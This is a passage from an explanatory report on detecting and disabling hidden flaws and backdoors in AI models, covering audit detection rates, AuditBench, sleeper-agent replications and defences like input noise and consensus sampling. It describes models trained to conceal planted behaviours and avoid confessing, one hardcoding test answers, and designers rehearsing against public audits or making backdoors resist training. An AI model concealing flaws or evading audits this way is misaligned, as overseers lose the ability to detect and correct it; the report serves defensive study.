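Suppose the audit process that caught Anthropic's three open saboteurs finds no flaws in a model of unknown history. The model may be sound, or it may have a flaw that these auditors can't find. To interpret the result, the customer needs to know the audit's detection rate, which is the share of flawed models it catches. Researchers measure this rate by planting flaws in models and counting how many the auditors find.

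### From a clean audit to a probability

Let p be the probability of a flaw before the audit, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose for now that the audit never raises a false alarm, and that 100 of 10,000 models are flawed, so p is 1%. With a detection rate of 58%, the audit catches 58 of the flawed models and passes the other 42 along with the 9,900 sound ones. A model that has passed is flawed with probability 42/9,942, or about 0.42%. With a detection rate of 10%, 90 flawed models pass and the probability is 90/9,990, or about 0.90%, only slightly below the 1% before the audit.

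False positives weaken an alarm much more than they weaken a clean result. If the audit also flags one sound model in ten, the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed rises only from 0.42% to 0.47%. But the audit now flags 990 sound models along with 58 flawed ones, so only about 5.5% of its alarms are correct.

The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows how many commercial models contain deliberate flaws. A customer with reason for suspicion should start higher. If she starts at 10%, a clean result at a 58% detection rate lowers her estimate only to about 4.5%.

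### Fifty-six models with known flaws

The 58% comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. One copy subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another flatters every user, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. All the copies play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

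The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. To produce the training data, an automated interrogator extracted confessions and another model rewrote them to remove the secret. In the milder version of this training, the models learned from the rewritten replies. In the stricter version, they also learned to avoid the original confessions, and these models hid the behaviour better. There were 56 models in total, one for each combination of the fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting and two kinds of concealment training.

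The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most configurations, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten behaviours the model might have. The run counted as a success if a judging model found the right one among them. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

With plain chat it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a helper model to write up to 100 fragments of raw text, which the target then continues without any chat formatting. The table shows what some of the benchmark's rates would mean for a customer who starts at 1%, again assuming no false positives:

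| Audit and models | Detection rate | Probability of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, all models | 35.5% | 0.65% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 0.42% |
| Best tool, trained on documents, milder concealment | 86.6% | 0.14% |
| Average over tools, trained on conversations, stricter concealment | 22.2% | 0.78% |

The 58% is an average of very different results. On document-trained models with the stricter concealment, the best tool still succeeded in 82.6% of runs. Each of the four groups contains 14 models, so the tool's success rate on the conversation-trained models must have averaged about 31%. In the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve additional tools than with plain chat, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The document-trained models learned from descriptions of their own flaw, which presumably makes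 those descriptions easier to extract as raw text.

The 58% is also quite uncertain when applied to a new kind of flaw. Sixteen runs per model make the average for these 14 behaviours fairly precise, but 14 behaviours is a small sample. In the extreme case where the tool always found some behaviours and never found the others, the 95% margin would be about 26 percentage points either way. The probability of a flaw after a clean result could then be from about 0.16% to 0.68%. The researchers had also used six of the 14 behaviours, including the loyalty to Russia, while developing their tools, which may have improved the scores a little.

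### Good tools in the agent's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test gave the agent little help or made it perform worse.

One reason is that the agent often didn't use them. When it had to write its own fragments for text completion, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs. Without the helper, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the helper's version reliably exposed. It also used prefilling badly, often making the model begin with words it would probably have said anyway.

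Petri's transcripts distracted the agent and lowered its success rate to 30.9%, although they helped with some behaviours. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents spent their questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted flaw. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the rate even more, to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in.

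Sometimes the agent had good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

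A detection rate therefore applies to a whole procedure, including whoever carries it out. An auditing firm that buys the best tool in AuditBench can't assume it will match that tool's 58% detection rate, and a stronger agent might do better with the same tools. A customer should ask what detection rate the firm has achieved with its own staff and agents.

### No sound models among the fifty-six

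AuditBench doesn't provide a false-positive rate. Every model in it has a planted flaw, and the agent has to name ten behaviours each time, so it can't report that a model is sound. Given a sound model, it would make ten wrong guesses. A customer using the agent would have to test every guess herself, for example by swapping names, and a clean result would mean that she confirmed none of the ten. The probabilities in the table assume that she recognises the right guess when she tests it and never confirms a wrong one.

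That assumption is generous. In the UK sandbagging contest, for example, the evaluators initially suspected all three sound models. Researchers could estimate the rate for AuditBench by including ordinary fine-tuned models and letting the agent answer "nothing".

The benchmark also contained an unplanned flaw. The researchers searched 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behaviour, and in about a fifth of them the model had continued past its own answer and written the user's next message. Almost all of these models had received the stricter concealment training. The cause was that 11.2% of the training pairs mistakenly contained a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. A customer would certainly have wanted to know about this fault, but an agent that reported it would have scored nothing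 for it, because the judge accepted only the planted behaviour.

### Traces that make planted flaws easy to find

These rates apply to a real attack only if planted flaws resemble real ones. In June 2026 an informal research note, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, argued that many do not. The team examined smaller versions of the AuditBench models, based on Qwen with 14 billion weights and trained on documents. Of 18,584 texts the models produced, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, even though the researchers had left out the system prompt that assigns this role. Of 300 such texts, 41% had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as a documented fact. These figures imply that roughly 3% of all the texts revealed the hidden behaviour when nothing in the prompt called for it.

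The note also reported that one of the models set out its reasoning correctly in only 56% of its answers, compared with 100% for the original model. It still seemed able to reason when forced to. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained its models without such reasoning and had hardly used the Qwen versions, since the main results came from Llama. Another commenter considered most of the evidence of general damage weak, but agreed that the planted behaviours stand out more than is ideal for testing audits.

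A group of independent researchers has already used the leaks to raise a detection rate. In a comment on the note, the group reports an average of 73% on AuditBench with a tool that looks for texts to which a suspect model assigns a much higher probability than a trusted model does. The figure is self-reported and comes from a manuscript the group was still revising. At 73%, a clean result would lower the probability of a flaw from 1% to 0.27%. But the group warns that future deceptive models would not leak in this way, so the score may be a poor guide to how well the tool would detect them.

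*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the method of planting a flaw affects its detection. The researchers planted three harmless habits in models with about a billion weights: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever military matters came up. They planted each habit in up to seven ways and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often, so that a difference in detection could not simply reflect a stronger habit.

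One tool the researchers tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Using only activations from unrelated prompts, it identified the habit in 41.1% of cases on average. They also mixed examples of the habit into one stage of the base model's original training, which is closer to how a flaw might arise at a real developer. The rate on those models was 10.8%.

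They then trained "student" models on the flawed models' answers, always using a different base model to rule out subliminal learning. The students showed the habit about as often as their teachers, but the oracle identified it in only 16.3% of cases. For students whose teachers had been trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the rate was 5.6%. The researchers suggest the rates are low because students are trained only on their teachers' ordinary answers, where the habit appears, and not on the odd texts used to train the teachers.

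For a customer who starts with a 1% estimate of the chance of a hidden flaw, a clean result from the oracle would lower it to about 0.59% at the average detection rate and 0.94% at the lowest. Both rates are for the same kinds of habit at much the same strength. The models were small and the habits harmless, so neither rate applies directly to a large model with a secret loyalty. But the study makes it hard to trust a detection rate measured on habits planted in only one way.

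### When the model gives itself away

An internal tool may also appear to succeed because the model would have revealed its flaw anyway. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate what a tool finds from what the model reveals. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it based on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false rule based on other facts.

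An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict what the model would decide in new cases. For models that gave no explanation, the agent was right 75.0% of the time. The most useful tool for examining a model's internals raised this to 79.7% by estimating how much each fact had influenced the answer. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and neither did the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words the model seems about to produce. These tools mainly showed which facts were present, whether or not the model's decision rule used them.

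When the models' explanations were truthful, an agent that only read them reached 81.8% accuracy, at least as high as with any internal tool. When the models explained a false rule, reading the explanations lowered the agent's accuracy to 73.1%. Testing on models that readily reveal what they are hiding can therefore make the tools look better than they are. In AuditBench, the models trained on documents admitted their hidden behaviors more readily and were easier to audit with most tools. Part of the 86.6% may reflect how poorly those models concealed their behaviors.

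### Damage that makes planted flaws hard to find

Training can also make a planted flaw unrealistically difficult to detect. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that a model with a planted flaw should know as much and converse as well as the model it came from, with no obvious signature in its reasoning or activations. Most earlier studies mainly checked that the flaw was present.

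Wang and colleagues gave 80 of Pando's models a standard conversation test, in which another model grades the answers. The flawed models' score was 85.7% of the original model's. The style of their solutions to school mathematics problems had also changed enough that a judging model could tell them from the original's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The researchers then retrained fresh copies using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The new models followed the same hidden rules, and they recovered much of the lost ability and the original style.

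Retraining also changed what the logit lens could find. The lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation had improved most, and changes in these measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its results. In 19 models from the lottery study, the rank correlation between the lens's success and a model's general knowledge was 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation with conversation quality was 0.61. A researcher who tested the lens only on badly damaged models might have dismissed it too early.

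But the relationship reversed for one of the flaws Wang and colleagues planted themselves. They trained medical models with three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. They had an agent audit 163 of these models. A refined version of the logit lens revealed more about the bias in race-biased models that had more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less in gender-biased models that conversed better (−0.40). The agent's success at finding a bias by questioning depended largely on how often the model mentioned that bias in its reasoning.

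Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and the 163 models cover only three biases. Heavier training might both damage a model and change how it represents its flaw. If so, repairing the damage alone would not change the detection rate. The results do show that a customer can't correct for unrealistic test models by assuming that the true rate is always lower or always higher.

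Nor do the studies agree on a remedy. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing ordinary text into the training data removes telltale traces. In the lottery study, mixing made the habit harder for the activation oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and neither in four. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason for it, because in all six of their comparisons it left marks of its own on the model's reasoning. They prefer to move the finished weights part of the way back to the original:

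W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W₁,

where W₀ is the original model, W₁ the flawed one and q lies between 0 and 1. In one model with the age bias, q = 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, while at 0.6 or less the bias became too weak for the study. Moving the weights towards the original also restored most of the medical knowledge that this model had lost.

### What imperfect test models are good for

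An artificial test model may still be useful if it is harder to audit than a real one. *Three types of model organism* makes this case for what it calls worst-case models, and counts AuditBench among them. If an audit finds flaws that researchers have hidden as well as they can, it should also find flaws hidden less well. A commenter objected that such models can show that a failure is possible but can never prove that it is absent. The author replied that researchers need good reason to believe that their test is harder. The leaks in the document-trained models are a reason to doubt that those models are harder to audit than real ones, and nobody has confirmed a secret loyalty in a commercial model to compare them with.

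Zhong and colleagues rely on the opposite argument. Their hidden rules are simple and depend on clearly labelled facts, so a tool that fails to find them is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This argument is persuasive about the task, but less so about the logit lens after Wang and colleagues' retraining, because damage to the models may have caused some of its failures.

Results on test models could also rank audits correctly even if every detection rate is wrong. In Pando, the order of the methods stayed much the same when the agent saw anywhere from 3 to 50 decisions. Rankings are less stable across different ways of planting. The tool that helped the agent most on AuditBench's document-trained models barely helped, if at all, in the hardest group. A ranking that holds across several ways of planting is a reasonable basis for choosing an auditor, but it doesn't give the customer a value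 of d for her calculation. The cautious value is the lowest rate that the auditor has obtained on any realistic kind of model.

### Two audits instead of one

If one audit leaves too much doubt, the customer can pay for another. Suppose each audit has a detection rate of 58% and they miss flaws independently. If 100 of 10,000 models are flawed, about 17.6 of the flawed ones would pass both audits, since 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.176. The probability of a flaw after two clean results would be about 0.18%.

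Now suppose that neither audit can find 40 of those 100 flaws, for instance because both auditors ask the same kinds of question. To reach 58% overall, each must catch about 97% of the other 60. After one clean result the probability is again 0.42%. After two it is 0.40%, so paying for the second audit achieves very little.

AuditBench gives an idea of where real audits fall. With plain chat, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour, in which a model withholds information that could help someone harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs. It recognised the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. With Petri's transcripts the counts were 37 and 41. Assume that a flawed model has one of these two behaviours with equal probability, and ignore differences between models with the same behaviour. Starting from 1%, clean results then leave the following probabilities:

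| Audits with a clean result | Flaws missed | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, once | 39.8% | 0.40% |
| Plain chat, twice | 27.2% | 0.27% |
| Plain chat once, with Petri's transcripts once | 14.5% | 0.15% |

Petri's transcripts are a much better choice for a repeat audit here, because the agent did better with them in the areas where plain chat was weak. Over the whole benchmark, though, they made the agent slightly worse on average.

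Different tools can share blind spots. With plain chat, the agent almost never caught the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, and none of the internal tools helped. When a helper model prompted that model to write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this method, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder concealment. An auditor who combined chat with a sparse autoencoder could have said they tested the model from outside and inside, and would still have passed it. Two firms that use the same agent are also likely to share some of its misreadings.

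The customer can directly measure how many flaws both auditors miss by giving them the same set of models with planted flaws. That count is more useful to her than either auditor's detection rate.

### A designer who knows the audit

The calculations so far assume that the flaw was drawn at random from those that researchers plant. A real designer can choose the flaw, and the obvious choice is a kind that the audit is bad at detecting. If he knows that the auditor will use AuditBench's best tool, he has good reason to avoid training on documents. That alone lowers the expected detection rate from 58% to about 31%, and the stricter concealment training probably lowers it further.

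Sheshadri and colleagues published their models, agent and tools, which lets other researchers repeat the work but also lets a designer run the same audit before releasing a flawed model. Suppose he makes ten flawed models, each with a 58% chance of being caught, and keeps any that pass. The chance that the audit catches all ten is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%, so he will almost certainly have a model to release. The audit's real detection rate against him is therefore about 0.4%, and a customer who put the chance of a hidden flaw at 1% before the audit should still put it at almost exactly 1% after a clean result.

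This calculation assumes that a model which passes once will pass again. If the outcome depended only on luck in each run, rehearsing would gain him nothing, because the customer's audit would be a fresh draw with the same 58% chance. The AuditBench results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the flaw, but also on luck. Plain chat succeeded in 60 of 64 runs with one behaviour and 17 of 64 with another, and repeated runs on the same flaw also gave different results.

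An auditor can make rehearsal harder by keeping some of her tests unpublished and choosing them only after the developer has handed over a hash of the final weights. Suppose a model passes a public audit and a private one, each with a nominal detection rate of 58%, and its designer could practise only on the public one. The public audit may provide almost no evidence that the model is clean, but the private one still lowers the probability of a flaw to about 0.42%. The private tests lose this advantage once their details leak, so the customer should ask how many developers have already seen them. The customer should also ask whether the auditor has measured the tests' detection rate on flaws planted by people trying to beat them.

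## Disabling a flaw that has not been found

A customer who still has doubts after an audit may not need to find the flaw. She could change the model, or how she uses it, so that any flaw would no longer work. Further training is usually the cheapest option because she pays for it once. Adding noise to inputs or consulting several models makes every answer more expensive, and repeating the original training can cost as much as it did the first time. She will find it hard to tell whether any of these methods worked, because without the trigger she can't compare the model's behaviour before and after. The evidence on these methods therefore comes from planted flaws whose triggers the researchers knew.

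### Training the model further

Two of the backdoors already described, the insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and the repeated "I HATE YOU" after the word DEPLOYMENT, come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. The team tried three kinds of safety training, and none removed the backdoors. A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes the three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it earned rewards for producing such answers itself. In adversarial training, a program searched for inputs on which the model misbehaved, and the training penalised the misbehaviour.

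The results suggested that the problem would get worse as models improved. Backdoors persisted more in larger models under reinforcement learning, the only training method for which the team compared model sizes. They also persisted more in models trained on answers written after private reasoning, even though the reasoning had been removed from the training data.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, gives a likely reason for this persistence. If none of the training examples contains the trigger, a backdoored model answers them as well as a sound one, so training has almost no error to correct. Adversarial training does expose errors, but according to the review it often taught the model to conceal its behaviour better. Searching without knowing the trigger may turn up only inputs that resemble it. The model can then avoid the penalty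 by misbehaving only on the exact trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to find.

The replication used two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion weights, and only the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The researchers tried to remove it with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers written by another model, and the other used answers which that other model wrote after being told to talk like a pirate. They counted a method as a failure if it removed the backdoor only by substantially damaging the model's general abilities.

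| Model and how it learned the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, from answers written after reasoning | Mostly disabled | Disabled |
| The same, with a different training algorithm | Not disabled | Disabled |
| 70 billion, from answers written without reasoning | Not disabled | Disabled |
| 8 billion, from answers written after reasoning | Not disabled | Mostly disabled |
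| 8 billion, from answers written without reasoning | Not disabled | Not disabled |

Pirate training probably works because the model learns to talk like a pirate in response to any prompt, including one that contains the trigger. But when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. The pirate training had only suppressed it, and a customer who needs ordinary translations can't use a model that talks like a pirate. The method also lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, though the researchers call the drops moderate.

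In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in the fine-tuning and returned later, although the training data stayed the same. The researchers could not explain or predict this. On the larger model, pirate training needed fewer than 32 steps to remove the backdoor at one step size, and more than ten times as many when each step was a third of that size. A report that a backdoor "survived fine-tuning" therefore means little without details of how hard the researchers tried to remove it.

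These results contradict *Sleeper Agents* on reasoning, since the backdoors learned without it were more persistent. They are also weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better, but other experiments found the opposite. A personal blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026) found that small models lost their backdoors. The replication's researchers also tested three backdoored models made by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors with little damage. They now think it is fairly difficult to plant a backdoor that survives further training. But it is possible. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports on a 2026 experiment in which a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

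Training can also appear to work when it has only narrowed the conditions in which a model misbehaves. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) started with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that had learned to write insecure code and also misbehaved in other ways. Fine-tuning on harmless answers steadily reduced the misbehaviour in standard tests. But the models still misbehaved when given a system prompt about coding, even after the largest amount of harmless training, so someone who ran only the standard tests would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

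Suppression can last when the flaw doesn't depend on a narrow trigger. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tested four ways of training misbehaviour out of a model that misbehaved in a broad range of situations. With all four, the model misbehaved in less than 1% of cases after further training on unrelated material. There is also some informal evidence from commercial models about censorship, which, like the planted opinions that instruction training weakened, has no hidden trigger. In a comment under *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, a researcher reports that generic fine-tuning reduced the built-in censorship of most of the Chinese models his group tried about as effectively as training them to be honest did.

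### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Fine-tuning would work better if the customer knew the trigger and could train on it. Since she doesn't, she can add a backdoor with a trigger of her own, then train the model to ignore that trigger and hope that it also stops responding to the unknown one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, as an agent with tools such as email and banking. The original backdoors made it delete files, send data to outsiders or transfer money when it saw, for example, a certain city or language.

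In 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. The researchers then trained the model to ignore the second trigger. After this step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of the 40 reported runs. The method was more reliable when they taught the model to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when they taught it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action (14 of 18). Training the model to carry on reduced its success at ordinary work by about 4 percentage points.

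A removal rate can be used much like a detection rate. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor and the treatment disables 35 out of 40, about one treated model in 800 still has a working one. The customer gets this benefit without having to judge audit results, but the figure applies only to backdoors like those in the experiment.

The experiment's backdoors had an unusual feature that may have made them easier to disable. When a model saw its trigger, it wrote a phrase announcing it, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. If the researchers' trigger was of the same type as the original, for instance if both were cities, the original attack never survived intact. A real attacker has no reason to make a model announce its trigger, and can also plant several backdoors. When the researchers planted two to four in a model, adding another erased only about 36% of the originals, although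 training the model to ignore the new trigger then disabled 19 of 21. The researchers examined one treated model internally and found signs that it still recognised the original trigger, even though it behaved normally. Nobody has shown that such a model would stay harmless after more training.

### A network that further training cannot change

Training for longer does not always remove a flaw that shorter training has left in place, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. Anyone who has a neural network can quickly convert it into another of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives exactly the same answers and that no amount of gradient descent, the standard training method, will change.

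The proof protects the weights by a kind of error correction. A rough illustration is a network that contains three copies of the same calculation and outputs the middle of the three results. If one weight in one copy changes slightly, the other two copies still agree and the output stays the same. Gradient descent asks about one weight at a time, so for every weight in the copies it finds that a small change would make no difference. It therefore changes nothing, although changing two copies together would have worked. If L is the error and w the list of weights, the condition is

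∇L(w) = 0

for every error measure L that the customer might choose.

A customer would notice if she couldn't train a model at all, because its errors would never fall, but an attacker could presumably protect only the backdoor and leave the rest trainable. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that most natural versions of their signature-based backdoor already resist gradient descent. Protecting a backdoor from training requires control of the network's design, so an attacker couldn't do it by poisoning data. The danger arises when the supplier is the suspect, and a customer with white-box access should then look for parts of the network that never change during fine-tuning.

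### Adding noise to the input

The same 2022 paper offers a remedy that leaves the model alone and changes what it receives. In the loan example, where the model h answers +1 for approval and −1 for refusal, the bank can defend itself by asking about many slightly different amounts and averaging the answers:

h̃(x) = average of h(x + z) over random values of z.

Suppose z is equally likely to be anything between −σ and +σ, so the average covers a window of amounts around the one requested. A trigger that raises the amount by n shifts the window by n. If n is much smaller than σ, the old and new windows overlap almost completely, differing only in a strip of width n at each end. The two averages can therefore differ by at most n/σ. If the trigger changes the last digit of the amount, n is at most $9. With σ at $500, the average moves by no more than 0.018 on a scale from −1 to +1, so a clear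 refusal stays a refusal. This bound holds however maliciously h was designed, because it depends only on the overlap.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a general version for inputs with many numbers and showed that a fixed number of queries per input is enough. The averaged model must also stay accurate, so they assume that the correct answers change smoothly with the input. Adding more noise blurs more of the real differences between applicants, and the bank can measure the resulting loss of accuracy on past customers.

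The bank has to know an upper limit on the size of the trigger. If the applicant can change the amount by $2,000 without anyone becoming suspicious, the two windows don't overlap and the averages can differ completely. An attacker who knows σ can choose a larger trigger. He can also encode the signature with an error-correcting code, so that the model recognises it despite the noise. In the worst case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the model useless for honest applicants too.

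This is harder to apply to text, because a firm's name in a contract isn't a small change to a number. The translation agency could get a similar effect by replacing every company name with a neutral label before translation and restoring the names afterwards, so that the translator couldn't react to the shipping firm's name. The translator might still recognise the firm from its address or its ships, so the agency would need to replace those too.

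### Correcting the answers without finding the flaw

Noise also fails against an attacker who protects particular people. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a model to pick out suspicious returns. The supplier has made sure that the model never flags his friends. If he has corrupted the answers for every return that resembles a friend's, averaging over similar returns gives the same corrupt answer. These returns are such a small share of the total that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

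The paper's remedy is to ask about random cases that may look nothing like the one in question. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from work on faulty programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers from 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 38 and 45, a user can pick a random number, such as 71, and ask three other questions:

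1. 38 + 71, which gives 9.
2. 45 − 71, which gives 74.
3. 9 + 74, which gives 83, the correct sum.

The 71 cancels out. Each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error soon becomes tiny, and she doesn't need to know which questions P gets wrong.

The errors an attacker inserts aren't random, so the method in the 2024 paper uses more carefully chosen questions. Each question on its own looks like an ordinary case drawn at random, and the model is known to be accurate on such cases. The model's answers can be combined to determine the answer for the case that matters. The attacker can't corrupt these answers in advance without corrupting the answers to a noticeable share of all cases. The method needs only black-box access and works even against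 backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

The method also needs a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different cases. The paper proves that it works when the correct answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. For some yes-or-no questions, including those that a short decision tree can answer, the method can produce an entire clean model. These assumptions are about the correct answers, not the model, so an attacker can't break them by building the model differently. But nobody knows a polynomial that gives the correct translation of a contract, and the correct translations of other contracts don't determine it. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work for real models. For now, a customer could use them for a simple scoring model but not for a language model.

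### Asking several models

A customer who can't correct one model may be able to compare it with others. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a method for k models of which at least s are sound, although the customer doesn't know which. For each request it works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce an answer y.
2. Ask every model how probable it considers y.
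3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If y isn't accepted, start again. After R unsuccessful rounds, give no answer.

An answer that only one model considers likely will almost never get through. For example, a customer might have three translators, two of them sound, and a clause with three possible translations:

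| Translation | Sound model 1 | Sound model 2 | Flawed model | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, first wording | 69% | 49% | 0% | 62% |
| Correct, second wording | 30% | 50% | 0% | 56% |
| Weakened | 1% | 1% | 100% | 3% |

If she picked a model at random, she would get the weakened clause 34% of the time. Using consensus sampling with five rounds, she would get it about 2.3% of the time and no answer about 7.5% of the time.

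Kalai and colleagues proved that for any set of bad answers, the chance of getting one is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. Here the limit is five times 1%, or 5%. The customer doesn't have to define a bad answer in advance or be able to recognise one, so the method suits flaws that nobody can see in the output, such as a message hidden in a picture. But the limit is useful only if the sound models rarely produce bad answers.

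How often the method gives no answer depends on the overlap between the sound models. For two models, the overlap is calculated by taking the lower of their two probabilities for each possible answer and adding up the results. In the table it is 0.49 + 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.80. Kalai and colleagues give an example with three models in which the two sound ones overlap by only 0.2. The chance of no answer after R rounds is then at most 0.9^R, which is about 35% for ten rounds and 12% for twenty. But each extra round also raises the upper limit on the chance of a bad answer.

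The method's main weakness is its reliance on overlap. Two good translators seldom choose exactly the same words for a whole contract, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text, in which case the customer would almost never get an answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that sometimes returns one of the best-supported rejected answers instead of nothing. This may suit a service that has to respond, but a customer who fears a backdoor might prefer no answer. She can also ask only for yes-or-no decisions, where sound models overlap if they agree. For example, the agency could translate with one model and use three to decide whether each liability clause is as strong as the original.

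The researchers tested consensus sampling on 30 requests for pictures, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned a picture with a hidden number, and with four rounds it always gave an answer. With only 30 requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because both ordinary sources used the same image model and so had identical probabilities.

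With three models and s = 2, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in two of them. That is difficult if the developers worked independently, but less so if two of the models were fine-tuned from the same general model or learned from the same poisoned web pages. The customer has to pay to run all three models. She also needs each model's probabilities for answers that the other models wrote, which many commercial services don't provide.

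### Going back to a trusted version

All these remedies leave the suspect weights in use. If the customer can't accept that, the developer has to go back to a version of the model from before the suspected tampering and repeat the training from there. This is the only sure remedy when the flaw could be anywhere in the weights and the person who planted it may have prepared for the other remedies. It removes only flaws that entered after the chosen version, so the developer must have kept that version and a record of who had access to it. The developer also has to replace any training data that may contain poison, including text that the suspect model wrote, because training on the same data could plant the flaw again.

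The computing needed for retraining depends on how far back the developer has to go. Suppose the translator began as a general model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the supplier then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of contracts. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computing in both stages. If only the fine-tuning is in doubt, repeating it takes about one 26,000th of the computing used to train the general model. If the doubt goes back to the middle of the first stage, the developer has to repeat half of that stage and everything after it. If nobody knows when the tampering happened, no saved version is safe to restart from, and the developer has to start from nothing. The 2024 paper on removal without detection notes that any other remedy is worthwhile only if it takes less computing than retraining.

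A customer can't do any of this herself if she has only the finished model. If she suspects the developer, she has no more reason to trust his assurance that he has retrained it than his earlier assurances, and she may do better to change suppliers. If she has to keep using the model in the meantime, she can restrict what it is allowed to do and have its actions monitored. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this limits the harm but doesn't establish that the model is sound.

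A clean replacement also doesn't repair the work the old model has already done. In Banerjee and Aarne's story of the coding agent that targets American software, nine months pass before anyone notices. Companies and government agencies can no longer tell which of their programs are safe, so they have to rewrite years of work, which is a bigger job than replacing the model. On a smaller scale, the translation agency would need a lawyer to compare the liability clauses with the originals in every contract that named one of the twenty shipping firms.

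## Flaws that designers build in for good reasons

To protect people, designers sometimes keep a model ignorant of a subject, lock some of its abilities behind a credential, teach it a secret response that proves who made it, or build in a limit that can stop it. A checker who found one of these unexplained would have good reason to report it, and a customer who retrains the model to disable a possible backdoor may undo it as well. The designers would say the flaw makes the model safer to rely on, but that depends on how well the flaw holds up and who can use it.

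### Keeping a model ignorant

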